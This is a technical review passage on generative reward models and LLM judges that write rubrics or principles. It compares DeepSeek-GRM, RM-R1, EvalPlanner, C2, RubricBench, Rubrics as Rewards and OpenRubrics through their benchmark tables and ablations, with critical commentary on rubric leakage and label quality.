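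The label favours answer 2, so the judge would have been right if it had followed its own principles. This partly fits the optimistic view, since it suggests that closer adherence would improve accuracy. It also shows that DeepSeek-GRM's training doesn't guarantee adherence. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the judge's inability to check live prices and to possibly unbalanced weights. The label is questionable, though, because the prices in answer 2 are probably made up.

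### RM-R1's chain of rubrics

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers a second test, with a different team, data and base model. It introduces a family of pairwise judges with 7 to 32 billion parameters, most of them built on Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models. The judge first classifies the question as chat or reasoning. For a reasoning question, such as a maths problem, it solves the problem itself and compares the answers with its solution. For a chat question, it writes a weighted rubric, justifies the rubric and its weights, evaluates both answers, quoting or summarising them, and names a winner. Chen and colleagues call this a "chain of rubrics".

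Training had two stages. In the first, the model imitated about 8,700 judgments by stronger models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the initial set, and about a quarter of its verdicts were wrong. The team gave OpenAI's o3 each faulty judgment along with the correct answer, and o3 wrote a corrected version. This resembles DeepSeek's hinted sampling, because o3 was given the label. The second stage was GRPO on about 64,000 preference pairs, with a reward based only on the verdict. Chen and colleagues set the KL penalty coefficient to 0.001, compared with 0.08 for DeepSeek-GRM, so the rubrics had more freedom to change.

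To find out what each part contributed, they added the parts one by one to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured accuracy on RewardBench:

| Version | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| + reinforcement learning | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| + rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
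| + sorting into chat and reasoning | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| + imitation stage (RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

The rubric step raised accuracy by 0.6 points, or about 18 of 2,985 pairs. This is a cleaner comparison than DeepSeek's, because the version without rubrics could still reason in free text before its verdict. Reinforcement learning alone accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points between the original model and RM-R1. With rubrics, accuracy rose by 0.5 to 1.1 points on the chat and safety sections, where a supporter would expect a gain because quality is partly a matter of standards, and fell by 0.2 on reasoning. A supporter could also object that the table has no version with the imitation stage and without rubrics, so we can't tell from it how much rubrics contribute once the judge has good examples to learn from.

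RewardBench may also understate the effect of rubrics. Chen and colleagues trained another version of the same model to output a verdict with no text before it. It scored 90.9% on RewardBench, only half a point below RM-R1, so written reasoning of any kind adds little there. On RMB, a helpfulness and harmlessness benchmark, the gap was 7.1 points (65.9% against 73.0%). Chen and colleagues ran the rubric ablation only on RewardBench, so it is unclear whether rubrics matter more on RMB or the whole gap comes from the reasoning.

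Chen and colleagues also trained judges from versions of Qwen that had already learned long reasoning from the model DeepSeek-R1. The prompt for these judges, in the abridged form the paper prints, asks for a verdict and has no rubric step. The 32-billion-parameter version scored higher than the rubric-writing judge of the same size on RM-Bench (83.9% to 79.1%) but lower on RMB (69.8% to 73.0%). RM-Bench contains a lot of mathematics and code, so these results hint that rubrics suit helpfulness and safety better than problems with a checkable solution. They are only a hint because the two judges started from different models.

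Chen and colleagues also claim that RM-R1 adheres faithfully to its rubrics, and support this with a case study. A user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Chatbot A lists eleven without explanation, and chatbot B gives seven with explanations. A judge trained by reinforcement learning alone prefers A because its list is comprehensive and clear. RM-R1 writes a rubric that weights accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%. It then prefers B, the answer labelled as better, partly because it considers "vision loss" and "painful red or yellow skin lesions" not typical of the disease.

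The rubric is sensible, but the critique misapplies its most important criterion. Sickle-cell disease can damage the retina, and standard medical lists of its symptoms include vision problems. The verdict was right but rested partly on a false objection, and the verdict-only reward would still have given it full marks. One example in which the rubric and verdict agree also cannot establish that the judge followed the rubric, since a judge that preferred B from the start could have written the same text.

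The ablation also weakens the claim that reinforcement learning finds good criteria by itself. Chen and colleagues added the imitation stage because, they report, weaker models trained by reinforcement learning alone often fail to discover high-quality rubrics for chat questions. If so, much of the quality of RM-R1's rubrics comes from Claude and o3. This is consistent with the argument with $p(r)$, which implies only that training will favour the better rubrics among those the model writes.

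### EvalPlanner's plans

A few months before RM-R1, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed EvalPlanner, a pairwise judge from Meta, in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*. EvalPlanner writes an evaluation plan, applies it step by step to both answers, and gives a verdict. The plan can contain anything that helps, including criteria, tests for code or a reference answer. In one example from the paper, the user asks for two facts about a restaurant. The plan includes the expected answer and steps for checking that each response gives both facts, gets them right and adds nothing else.

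To make training data, Saha and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write five plans for each instruction without seeing the answers, so that each plan would describe how to judge the answers without judging them. The model then carried out each plan eight times, four times with the answers in each order. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on one correct output per instruction. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the better one more probable relative to the worse. They counted an output as better if its verdict was right. The trained judge has both answers in its prompt from the start, so only the plans it first learned from were written without access to them.

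EvalPlanner scored 93.9% on RewardBench, more than any earlier generative judge in the comparison. It also scored 65.4% on a set of 205 pairs in which only one answer meets every constraint in the prompt, up from 52.2% for the Llama-3.3 model it was trained from. A judge scores a point on this set only if it picks the right answer with the answers shown in both orders. Plans plausibly help on such prompts because a judge that writes down all the constraints is less likely to forget one.

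Saha and colleagues describe DPO as a way to improve both the plans and their execution. Their definition of the training pairs suggests that it acts directly only on the execution. Both outputs in a pair share one plan $z$ and differ in the execution and verdict that follow, which are $e^c, y^c$ in the better output and $e^r, y^r$ in the worse. DPO depends on the ratio of the two outputs' probabilities, and the plan cancels:

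$$\frac{\pi(z, e^c, y^c)}{\pi(z, e^r, y^r)} = \frac{\pi(z)\,\pi(e^c, y^c \mid z)}{\pi(z)\,\pi(e^r, y^r \mid z)} = \frac{\pi(e^c, y^c \mid z)}{\pi(e^r, y^r \mid z)}$$

In an ablation on RewardBench, the untrained model scored 84.0%, a version trained to output only a verdict scored 86.2%, and a version fine-tuned with plans and executions scored 86.8%. DPO then raised accuracy to 90.5%, the largest gain of any stage, although it does not train the plans directly. Learning to carry out a plan well therefore seems to have mattered more than learning to write a better one, though DPO could still have improved the plans indirectly because the same parameters produce both plans and executions.

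Another ablation is harder to reconcile with the idea that a judge should list its criteria. Saha and colleagues compared free-form plans, which reached 86.8%, with two stricter formats, verification questions (84.8%) and lists of criteria (83.9%). The list did no better than the untrained model and worse than the version that output only a verdict. However, these judges learned only from 2,500 mathematics problems, and a list of criteria helps least in mathematics, where a plan that works out the answer first has a clear advantage.

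## The case that most self-written criteria change nothing

A judge's average accuracy can stay the same either because its rubrics change nothing or because they correct as many verdicts as they make wrong. DeepSeek's team found that GPT-4o barely gained from its own principles, which fits both explanations. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, distinguished between them by looking at how a rubric affects a single verdict. They found that most self-written rubrics make almost no difference, and that of the few with large effects, some help and others hurt.

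### The shift in a single verdict

Kawabata and Sugawara built two judges, one from the Allen Institute for AI's Tulu3-8B-SFT and one from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They trained each with GRPO on 5,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, rewarding the right verdict and, to a lesser extent, the right format. They tested the judges on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style.

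For each pair, the original model, before this training, read the question and both answers and wrote a rubric, which consisted of a short analysis and a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The trained judge then assessed the pair with the rubric and without it. Let $c$ stand for the question and its two answers, $r$ for the rubric and $l$ for the labelled answer. The rubric's effect is the change in the probability that the judge gives to the correct label:

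$$\Delta = p(l \mid c, r) - p(l \mid c)$$

Suppose the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.70 on the blue-sky question without a rubric. If a rubric that stresses correctness raises this to 0.90, Δ is +0.20. If a rubric that stresses vividness instead lowers it from 0.70 to 0.45, Δ is −0.25 and the verdict flips.

For both models, Δ clustered tightly around zero. Harmful shifts clearly outnumbered helpful ones with Tulu3. Qwen3's shifts were more balanced, but helpful rubrics were still rare.

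The cluster of Δ values at zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probability already near 0 or 1 can't move much further in that direction. A judge that reasons in writing is often almost certain by the time it reaches its verdict, as Constitutional AI found. If a rubric moves the probability from 0.990 to 0.999, the odds rise about tenfold, but Δ is only 0.009. The cluster therefore shows that the rubrics seldom changed the verdict, but not that the judge ignored them.

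The rubric-free judge was prompted to include "the evaluation criteria for a high-quality response" in its analysis, so the experiment had no judge without criteria. Δ measures what a second list of criteria adds to the one the judge already writes. If the two lists are much the same, Δ will be close to zero however much the judge relies on them.

The result applies directly to the common practice of prompting a model for a rubric and pasting it into a judge's input. It applies only by analogy to judges like DeepSeek-GRM, whose principles correspond to the criteria in the judge's own analysis, not to the rubric handed to it. DeepSeek-GRM also wrote principles in every judgment it produced during training, while the judges in this experiment had no practice with a separate rubric.

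### Good rubrics and bad ones

A rubric could have no effect because the judge ignores it or because it contains nothing useful. To find out which, Kawabata and Sugawara sampled five rubrics for each pair and had OpenAI's GPT-5 rate every rubric from 1 to 5. They counted 4 and 5 as high quality and 1 and 2 as low quality, and kept 300 pairs that had at least one rubric of each kind. Every condition uses the same pairs, so differences in accuracy can't come from differences in question difficulty.

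| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 61.0 |
| Random | 48.3 | 62.4 |
| High quality | 58.5 | 74.7 |
| Low quality | 39.6 | 49.3 |

With random rubrics, Tulu3 gave about six fewer correct verdicts out of 300 and Qwen3 about four more, differences that could easily be chance. High-quality rubrics added about 25 correct verdicts for Tulu3 and 41 for Qwen3, while low-quality rubrics reduced them by about 32 and 35. A judge that ignored its rubrics would score the same whichever ones it received. Kawabata and Sugawara conclude that judges do respond to rubrics and that rubric quality is the bottleneck.

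How well the second half of this conclusion holds depends on what GPT-5 knew when it rated the rubrics. The prompt in the appendix shows that GPT-5 received the question, the two answers under the names A and B, and the rubric, but not the labels showing which answer was chosen. The main text seems to suggest otherwise, because it describes the ratings as based partly on how well a rubric distinguishes the chosen answer from the rejected one.

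But the rating scale still depends on which answer is better. The lowest rating goes to rubrics that would lead to incorrect judgments, for example because they are "biased toward the objectively worse response", and the highest to rubrics that would reliably guide any evaluator to the correct judgment. To apply this scale, GPT-5 has to decide for itself which answer is better. It is a far stronger model than the two judges, so it was presumably right most of the time. A "high quality" rubric is therefore partly one that favours the answer GPT-5 prefers. Choosing rubrics this way resembles the filtering in DeepSeek's preliminary experiment, except that it uses GPT-5's opinion instead of the label.

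The claim that judges respond to rubrics survives this objection, since selecting rubrics could not move a judge that ignored them. The claim that better standards produce better verdicts is less secure, because a hint about the winner would have the same effect. The rubrics could easily have contained hints, since their writer had read both answers, and the judge received the writer's analysis along with the checklist. In one published example, a user asks how to make bubble solution, and the analysis calls answer A incomplete and says answer B excels in completeness and helpfulness before the checklist begins.

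Hints about which answer is better don't fully explain the high ratings. On one mathematics problem, Tulu3 correctly identified answer A as more accurate in its rubric's analysis, but GPT-5 rated the rubric only 2. The rubric's checklist consisted of generic questions about whether the answer was complete and addressed the user's intent.

### A judge that can reject its rubric

Kawabata and Sugawara propose a remedy called C2, short for "Cooperative yet Critical". They train one model to write helpful rubrics and another to recognise unhelpful ones. Both start from the same base model, and the only supervision is ordinary preference pairs.

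The method begins by measuring how each rubric affects the base model's judgment. The measure is the margin, in which $\bar l$ stands for the answer that the label rejects:

$$m(r) = \log p(l \mid c, r) - \log p(\bar l \mid c, r)$$

A positive margin means that the judge favours the labelled answer. A rubric is helpful if $m(r) > \max(0, m_\emptyset)$ and misleading if $m(r) < \min(0, m_\emptyset)$, where $m_\emptyset$ is the margin without a rubric. For example, if the judge gives the labelled answer a probability of 60% without a rubric, the margin is about 0.41. A rubric that raises the probability to 90% has a margin of 2.20 and is helpful. One that lowers it to 30% has a margin of −0.85 and is misleading. One that lowers it to 55% is neither, because the judge is less confident but its verdict is still correct.

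For each of 5,000 training pairs, Kawabata and Sugawara sampled 16 rubrics, adding up to five more rounds if necessary, and kept the most helpful and the most misleading one. They found both kinds for 4,903 pairs with Tulu3 and 4,648 with Qwen3. So in more than nine cases out of ten, the base model could reach either verdict depending on which of its own rubrics it had read. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that rubrics do nothing. But some of the effect may be noise, since a judge's verdicts can vary from run to run, and picking the extremes from at least 16 runs exaggerates the variation. Running the judge equally often without a rubric would show how much of the effect is noise.

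DPO then trains the rubric writer on the helpful and misleading rubrics, with the helpful rubric as the better output. GRPO trains the judge on pairs without a rubric, pairs with a helpful one and pairs with a misleading one. When given a rubric, the judge must label it helpful or misleading before giving its verdict. The verdict accounts for 60% of the reward, the label for 30% and the format for 10%. After training, if the judge labels a rubric misleading, the system discards the rubric and runs the judge again without one.

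The results are accuracies in percent, averaged over the benchmarks RewardBench, RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. JudgeBench tests whether a judge can recognise factually and logically correct answers, and counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right with the answers in both orders.

| Judge | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.3 | 75.0 |
| Trained judge, no rubric | 55.0 | 74.7 |
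| Trained judge, self-written rubrics | 52.8 | 75.6 |
| Trained judge, rubrics from Qwen3-32B | 70.4 | 78.4 |
| C2 | 58.3 | 78.5 |

C2 scores 3.3 points higher than the trained Tulu3 judge and 3.8 higher than the Qwen3 one. Self-written rubrics without the new training lowered Tulu3's score by 2.2 points and raised Qwen3's by 0.9, about what one would expect from the RM-Bench experiments. C2 generates about 2.3 to 2.4 times as much text as a judge without rubrics, but the extra text doesn't explain its lead. When Kawabata and Sugawara gave the ordinary judge a matching number of extra runs on RewardBench and took a majority vote, C2 was still about two to three points ahead.

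In the table, rubrics written by Qwen3-32B raised the Tulu3 judge by 15.4 points. On JudgeBench alone, they raised it from 35.8% to 59.2%. Qwen3-32B read both answers before writing its rubrics, and many JudgeBench questions have a correct solution that a stronger model is more likely to find. Some of the gain probably comes from rubrics that reveal which answer the stronger model favored, as may have happened when Gemma received GPT-4o's principles. Qwen3-8B, which had less to learn from Qwen3-32B, gained only 3.7 points.

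Kawabata and Sugawara removed the parts of C2 one at a time and averaged accuracy over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. The full system scores 64.5% with Tulu3 and 83.5% with Qwen3. Replacing the trained rubric writer with the base model lowers accuracy by 1.2 points with Tulu3 and 1.5 with Qwen3, while replacing the critical judge with the ordinary one lowers it by 1.8 and 2.3. They infer that knowing which rubrics to trust matters more than writing better ones.

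The two losses differ by less than a point for both models, and the replacement judge has never practised with rubrics of any kind, so it lacks more than a critical attitude. Another variant makes a better case for scepticism. When Kawabata and Sugawara left the misleading rubrics out of the training, accuracy fell to 60.9% for Tulu3 and 80.7% for the other model, the largest loss for both. The ordinary Tulu3 judge averages 61.4% on the same three benchmarks with no rubric, so a Tulu3 system that learned only from helpful rubrics was no better than one that had never used them.

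Bad rubrics also reduce the critical judge's accuracy less. On the 300 pairs from the earlier experiment, Kawabata and Sugawara varied the mix from nine good rubrics for every bad one to nine bad rubrics for every good one. The ordinary judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52% with Qwen3 and from 53% to 39% with Tulu3. C2's accuracy fell from 76% to 70% with Qwen3 and from 51% to 46% with Tulu3.

Even a good rubric cannot prevent every mistake. In one published failure, a user wants a C++ function that returns a fixed number of values, and answer A contains an endless loop. The rubric includes a warning against this kind of loop. The judge's output describes the rubric as helpful but attributes the loop to answer B, and the judge picks A.

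C2's rubrics did improve with training. In a blind review of 80 rubrics from each source, Kawabata and Sugawara found no errors in 52.5% of those from the trained Qwen3 writer, compared with 35.0% of those from the base model. The share that relied on vague questions fell from 33.8% to 5.0%, while the share that imposed requirements the user had not made rose from 12.5% to 18.8%. Their list of errors has no category for rubrics that give away the winner. This omission matters because training on the margin rewards any text that moves the judge towards the label, including a hint about the winner.

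### How much better human rubrics are

If rubric quality is the bottleneck, human-written rubrics should help much more than model-written ones. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RubricBench* on 1,147 answer pairs covering chat, instruction following, science and mathematics, code and safety. Two expert annotators independently wrote a rubric for each instruction without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two versions. Most final rubrics contain four to six yes-or-no questions.

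Each of seven judges then assessed the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote from the instruction, and with the human rubric. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
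| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

Six of the seven judges gained between 1.6 and 6.5 points from their own rubrics, and DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 19 from a very low start. Human rubrics added another 22 to 28 points. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern in its own run of the benchmark. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 55.2% without a rubric, 59.0% with its own and 83.1% with the human ones. The newer GPT-5.4 scored 61.1% without a rubric and 60.3% with its own, so a stronger model doesn't necessarily write more useful rubrics for itself.

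The comparison between the last two columns is the best evidence so far that the content of criteria can determine verdicts. The objection that judges gain from writing extra text, whatever it contains, doesn't apply here, because the judge works through a checklist in both conditions and the model-written checklists are usually longer. Leakage is also unlikely, because the annotators had not read the answers.

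The size of the gap depends partly on the choice of pairs, because Zhang and colleagues selected ones that tend to mislead judges. They kept a pair only if its instruction was complex, if the worse answer looked better on the surface (for instance, because it was at least 1.5 times as long), or if model judges made two or more reasoning errors. This is why some judges score well below the 50% expected from guessing. On ordinary pairs, judges are right more often without help, so human rubrics would improve accuracy less.

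In one of their examples, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but doesn't give an interest rate. The human rubric rewards an answer that asks for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic under an assumed rate, so it favours an answer that assumes 3% over one that asks, which reverses the verdict. The model's rubric looks like a reasonable list of standards for a savings calculation, and nothing in it would alert a reader to the problem.

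Such omissions are common. Zhang and colleagues compared human rubrics with those from five methods of prompting a model, using another model to match the items. The model-written rubrics covered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of their items matched no human criterion. The matching rule was strict, so an unmatched item may still be sensible. Sampling more rubrics didn't help GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy fell from 48.0% with four to 46.8% with 32. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with only two randomly chosen human criteria.

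Sun and colleagues suggest this happens because models tend to write rubrics that describe a good answer in general terms, such as clarity and completeness, and two close answers usually share those qualities. A criterion can affect the verdict only if one answer meets it and the other fails it. In the blue-sky example, "easy to read" would not separate A from B, but "correct explanation" would. A generic rubric would thus produce the cluster at zero that Kawabata and Sugawara found, even if the judge followed it faithfully.

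Self-written rubrics can also make a judge less accurate. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites Shen and colleagues, who found that naively generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% to 42.9%.

Rubric quality affects human judges too. On a random sample of 100 RubricBench pairs, human evaluators picked the labelled answer 92% of the time with human rubrics, but only 61% of the time with rubrics by Google's Gemini. Gemini scored 83% with the human rubrics and 54% with its own. The test didn't have people judge without a rubric, so it can't show whether Gemini's rubrics misled them or just failed to help.

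With human rubrics, the judges also stayed far below 100%, and Zhang and colleagues found cases where a judge overrode a correct rubric. In one, the rubric requires a complete replacement for a function in the user's program. The judge notes that answer B lacks one, then chooses B for its better diagnosis. In another, both answers meet every criterion, and the judge breaks the tie with a standard that isn't in the rubric. DeepSeek-GRM similarly went against its own weights on the cryptocurrency question.

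### When a checklist is worth adding

If most verdicts would be the same with or without a rubric, it may make sense to use one only when the judge is unsure. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea. GPT-4o wrote checklists from the question alone, using six sets of instructions, for eight judges. The judges were GPT-4o itself and seven smaller open models, so only GPT-4o was using its own criteria.

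Each judge first assessed every case ten times without a checklist. The researchers then added a checklist only where the ten assessments disagreed by more than a set amount. In pairwise comparisons on LLMBar, a benchmark that includes answers designed to mislead judges, this selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type. All 20 came from four of the eight judges. When judges scored single answers from 1 to 5, no combination showed a significant difference.

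Whether checklists helped also depended on the type of task. In pairwise comparison, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist. In scoring, no judge did worst without one, and half did worst with the standard checklist. Furuhashi and colleagues suggest that checklists add little to pairwise accuracy in small models because the judges may already consider the same points implicitly. This redundancy could also explain the near-zero shifts in C2.

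They then removed checklist items one at a time, with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, to see which ones mattered. On LLMBar, most removals changed the average of the ten votes by no more than 0.1, or about one vote in ten. In the checklists that had made the judge agree less with people, roughly 40% of the items were harmful, meaning that removing them improved agreement, but most of their individual effects were also small.

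Furuhashi and colleagues read 204 of the most harmful items and judged 177 of them (87%) usable. Many matched criteria people had written for the same questions. The researchers suspect the problem was inconsistent human scores rather than bad criteria. On the scoring benchmark, the correlation between human raters was only 0.35 for easy tasks and 0.52 for hard ones.

If a label is wrong, any method that measures a rubric by its effect on agreement with that label will count a sound rubric as misleading when it leads the judge to the better answer. Kawabata and Sugawara took their training labels from UltraFeedback, part of which DeepSeek's team had relabelled because of its poor quality. Some of the rubrics that C2's judge learned to reject may therefore have been good.

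## The case for separating the author of the criteria from the judge

C2 deals with unreliable rubrics by letting the judge reject them. Other researchers would rather give the judge less freedom, because they think criteria constrain a verdict only when the system is designed to enforce them. One way to do this is to get the criteria from a source other than the judge, so that the judge cannot tailor them to a verdict it already favours. The other is to have the judge decide only whether an answer meets each criterion, while a program calculates the score.

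Having a separate model write the rubric and having a program add up the scores guard against different failures. A judge can ignore a rubric that another model wrote, and a program can correctly add up scores on criteria that the judge invented to favour the answer it preferred. DeepSeek-GRM has neither safeguard, since one network reads the answers, writes the principles and chooses the scores.

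### Rubrics as rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions, while the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, stayed fixed. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers, the judge scored them using a rubric, and GRPO trained the model on those scores.

Two stronger models wrote the rubrics, GPT-4o for about 20,000 medical prompts and o3-mini for about 20,000 science prompts. Each model received the question and a reference answer from the source dataset, and wrote an average of 7.5 criteria per question. It marked each criterion as Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, using Pitfall for common mistakes.

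One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The essential criteria in its rubric are that the answer applies the right formula and recommends about 150 milliequivalents, so the rubric is partly an answer key. Its author hadn't seen the answers that the judge would assess, so the rubric couldn't favour one of them, but it did give the judge medical knowledge that GPT-4o-mini may have lacked. Such knowledge can make a large difference, as it did when DeepSeek-GRM received the correct solutions.

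Gunjal and colleagues turned a rubric into a reward in two ways. In the first, the judge assesses each criterion independently, and a program computes

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however long the rubric is. Essential criteria weigh 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. The pitfalls are worded positively for this purpose ("avoids misinformation"), so an answer earns the weight by avoiding the mistake.

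In the second, the judge reads the whole rubric with its category labels and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The prompt tells the judge to consider the criteria "holistically", with no formula for combining them.

The blue-sky question and its two answers show the difference. Suppose the rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that air scatters blue light more than red (Essential) | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
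| Uses words that a ten-year-old knows (Important) | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Includes a vivid image (Optional) | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids the claim that the sky reflects the sea (Pitfall) | 0.9 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The weights add up to 2.9. Answer A earns 2.6 of this, a reward of 0.90, and answer B earns 1.0, a reward of 0.34. If a developer raises the weight of vividness from 0.3 to 1.0, A falls to 0.72 and B rises to 0.47, and with any weight above 1.9, B wins. The derivative of the reward gives the general rule:

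$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial w_j} = \frac{c_j - r}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Raising the weight of a criterion that an answer meets raises the answer's reward, and raising the weight of one it fails lowers the reward. The only exceptions are answers that meet every criterion or none, which get 1 or 0 regardless of the weights.

With a single overall rating, the judge might give A a 9 and B a 3. If the developer then relabels vividness as Essential, the design allows the judge either to lower A's rating or to return 9 and 3 again.

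The pitfall about the sea counted as leakage when a judge wrote it after reading answer B, but an author who has only the question and a reference answer could include it because the mistake is common. The same criterion can therefore be a fair standard or a leak, depending on what its author knew.

### What the rubrics added

Criteria can help even when the score isn't computed from them. Gunjal and colleagues got better results when the judge used the rubric to give a single overall rating than when the reward was a fixed weighted sum. They describe such sums as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle. Compared with a judge that rated answers without a rubric, the overall rating with a rubric improved the trained model's score by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms. HealthBench consists of 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians,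 and GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

GPT-4o-mini provided the training rewards and also graded the HealthBench answers, so a model that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's leniency would score well both in training and on HealthBench. GPQA-Diamond doesn't have this problem because each question has one correct option, so the smaller gain there is more reliable evidence.

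In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues compared sources of rubrics. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. When the judge had a rubric, it gave one overall rating.

| Training reward | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9 |
| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
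| Rubric written by people | 34.8 |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9 |

A rubric written from the question alone added 8.1 points, even though the judge did not have to follow it. The reference answer then added half as many points.

The rubric's author did not have to be a different model from the judge, either. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the rubrics without reference answers, the trained model scored 32.7%, compared with 32.4% for rubrics by o3-mini and 34.2% for rubrics by GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge, so the only separation here was that it wrote the criteria in an earlier step, without seeing the answers.

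The weights mattered little. The trained model scored 37.2% with all the criteria and their category labels, and 38.8% without the labels. What appears to be the same full setup scored 35.9% in the earlier comparison, so a difference of a point or two may be noise rather than evidence that the labels do harm. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that the judge was carefully balancing the criteria. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%.

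Gunjal and colleagues also tested the judges directly, on about 3,000 pairs of medical answers. Each pair contained an answer that clinicians had approved and a deliberately worse version written by OpenAI's o3. Rubrics made judges of every size more accurate, and small judges improved most. The largest gains came from rubrics written with a reference answer, which was probably the clinician-approved answer in the pair. If so, the rubric's author had read the answer that was supposed to win. Rubrics written without a reference are the fairer test, and judges were still more accurate with them than with no rubric.

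The advantage varied with the judge that supplied the training rewards. Rubrics raised the trained model's score by 4.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini, but by only 0.8 with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge and 0.1 with a 14-billion-parameter one.

### OpenRubrics

A developer can also train the author and the judge as two specialised models. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B to build a system called Rubric-RM. One copy writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and the other reads the prompt, the rubric and both answers, then picks the better answer.

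The training rubrics came from GPT-4.1-mini, which received the prompt, the answers and labels showing which answer was better. It had to write "hard rules", which restate explicit requirements such as a word limit, and "principles", which generalise from the differences between the better and worse answers. A model then judged each pair with the rubric, and the researchers kept only rubrics that led to the labelled verdict.

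These rubrics were written with knowledge of the label, like DeepSeek's hinted judgments. But DeepSeek-GRM reads the answers whenever it writes principles, so even after training it can still work backwards from the answer it prefers. Rubric-RM's trained rubric writer sees only the prompt, so it can reproduce only criteria that are predictable from the prompt. For the blue-sky question, it could learn to require accuracy and simple words, but it could not add a criterion against mentioning the sea just because answer B mentions it.

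The instructions to GPT-4.1-mini also protect against leakage by banning principles that mention names, numbers or facts from the topic. But this would rule out "Explains that air scatters blue light", even though that principle separates the two answers and "is accurate and clear" may not. Gunjal and colleagues instead filled their rubrics with such facts.

OpenRubrics uses no reinforcement learning. The author learns to imitate the filtered rubrics, and the judge learns to imitate judgments that use them. The judge is instructed to pick out the most important objective rule as a "gatekeeper", go through the criteria for each answer, and then name a winner. The judge chooses the winner itself, without a program to add up the criteria.

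The results below are averages of ten accuracies, including several on instruction following.

| Judge | Average |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to write a rubric and then judge | 57.7 |
| RM-R1, 7 billion parameters | 61.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite without a rubric | 64.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite with rubrics by GPT-4.1-mini | 71.3 |
| Rubric-RM, 8 billion parameters | 70.1 |

Liu, Xu and colleagues attribute the 12.4-point gain over the prompted Qwen3-8B to the quality of their rubrics. The comparison can't establish this, because the fine-tuning also trained the model to judge, and the team didn't test a fine-tuned judge without a rubric. They also didn't test training rubrics that were written without the labels or left unfiltered.

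The two Gemini rows are a better test, since neither involves any training. Adding another model's rubrics raised the average by 6.4 points, but more than two thirds of that gain came from two of the ten scores, both from RewardBench 2. Accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5% on precise instruction following, and from 63.4% to 79.6% on judging whether an answer stays focused on the question. The other eight scores rose by 2.3 points on average, and accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 89.6% to 79.6%. A separate rubric seems to help most when the prompt contains explicit requirements that a judge might overlook.

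### Rubric-ARM

Xu and colleagues' Rubric-ARM trains a rubric writer and a judge in alternation. It starts from the same kind of fine-tuning as OpenRubrics, which many of the same researchers worked on, and adds reinforcement learning. As before, the writer sees only the prompt.

The judge and the writer receive different rewards. The judge earns a point for choosing the labelled answer and an additional reward for following the required format. In that format, it explains how each answer does on each criterion, then gives an overall justification and a verdict. The writer earns a point when the judge picks the labelled answer using the writer's rubric. Each model stays fixed while the other learns, and the judge is trained first.

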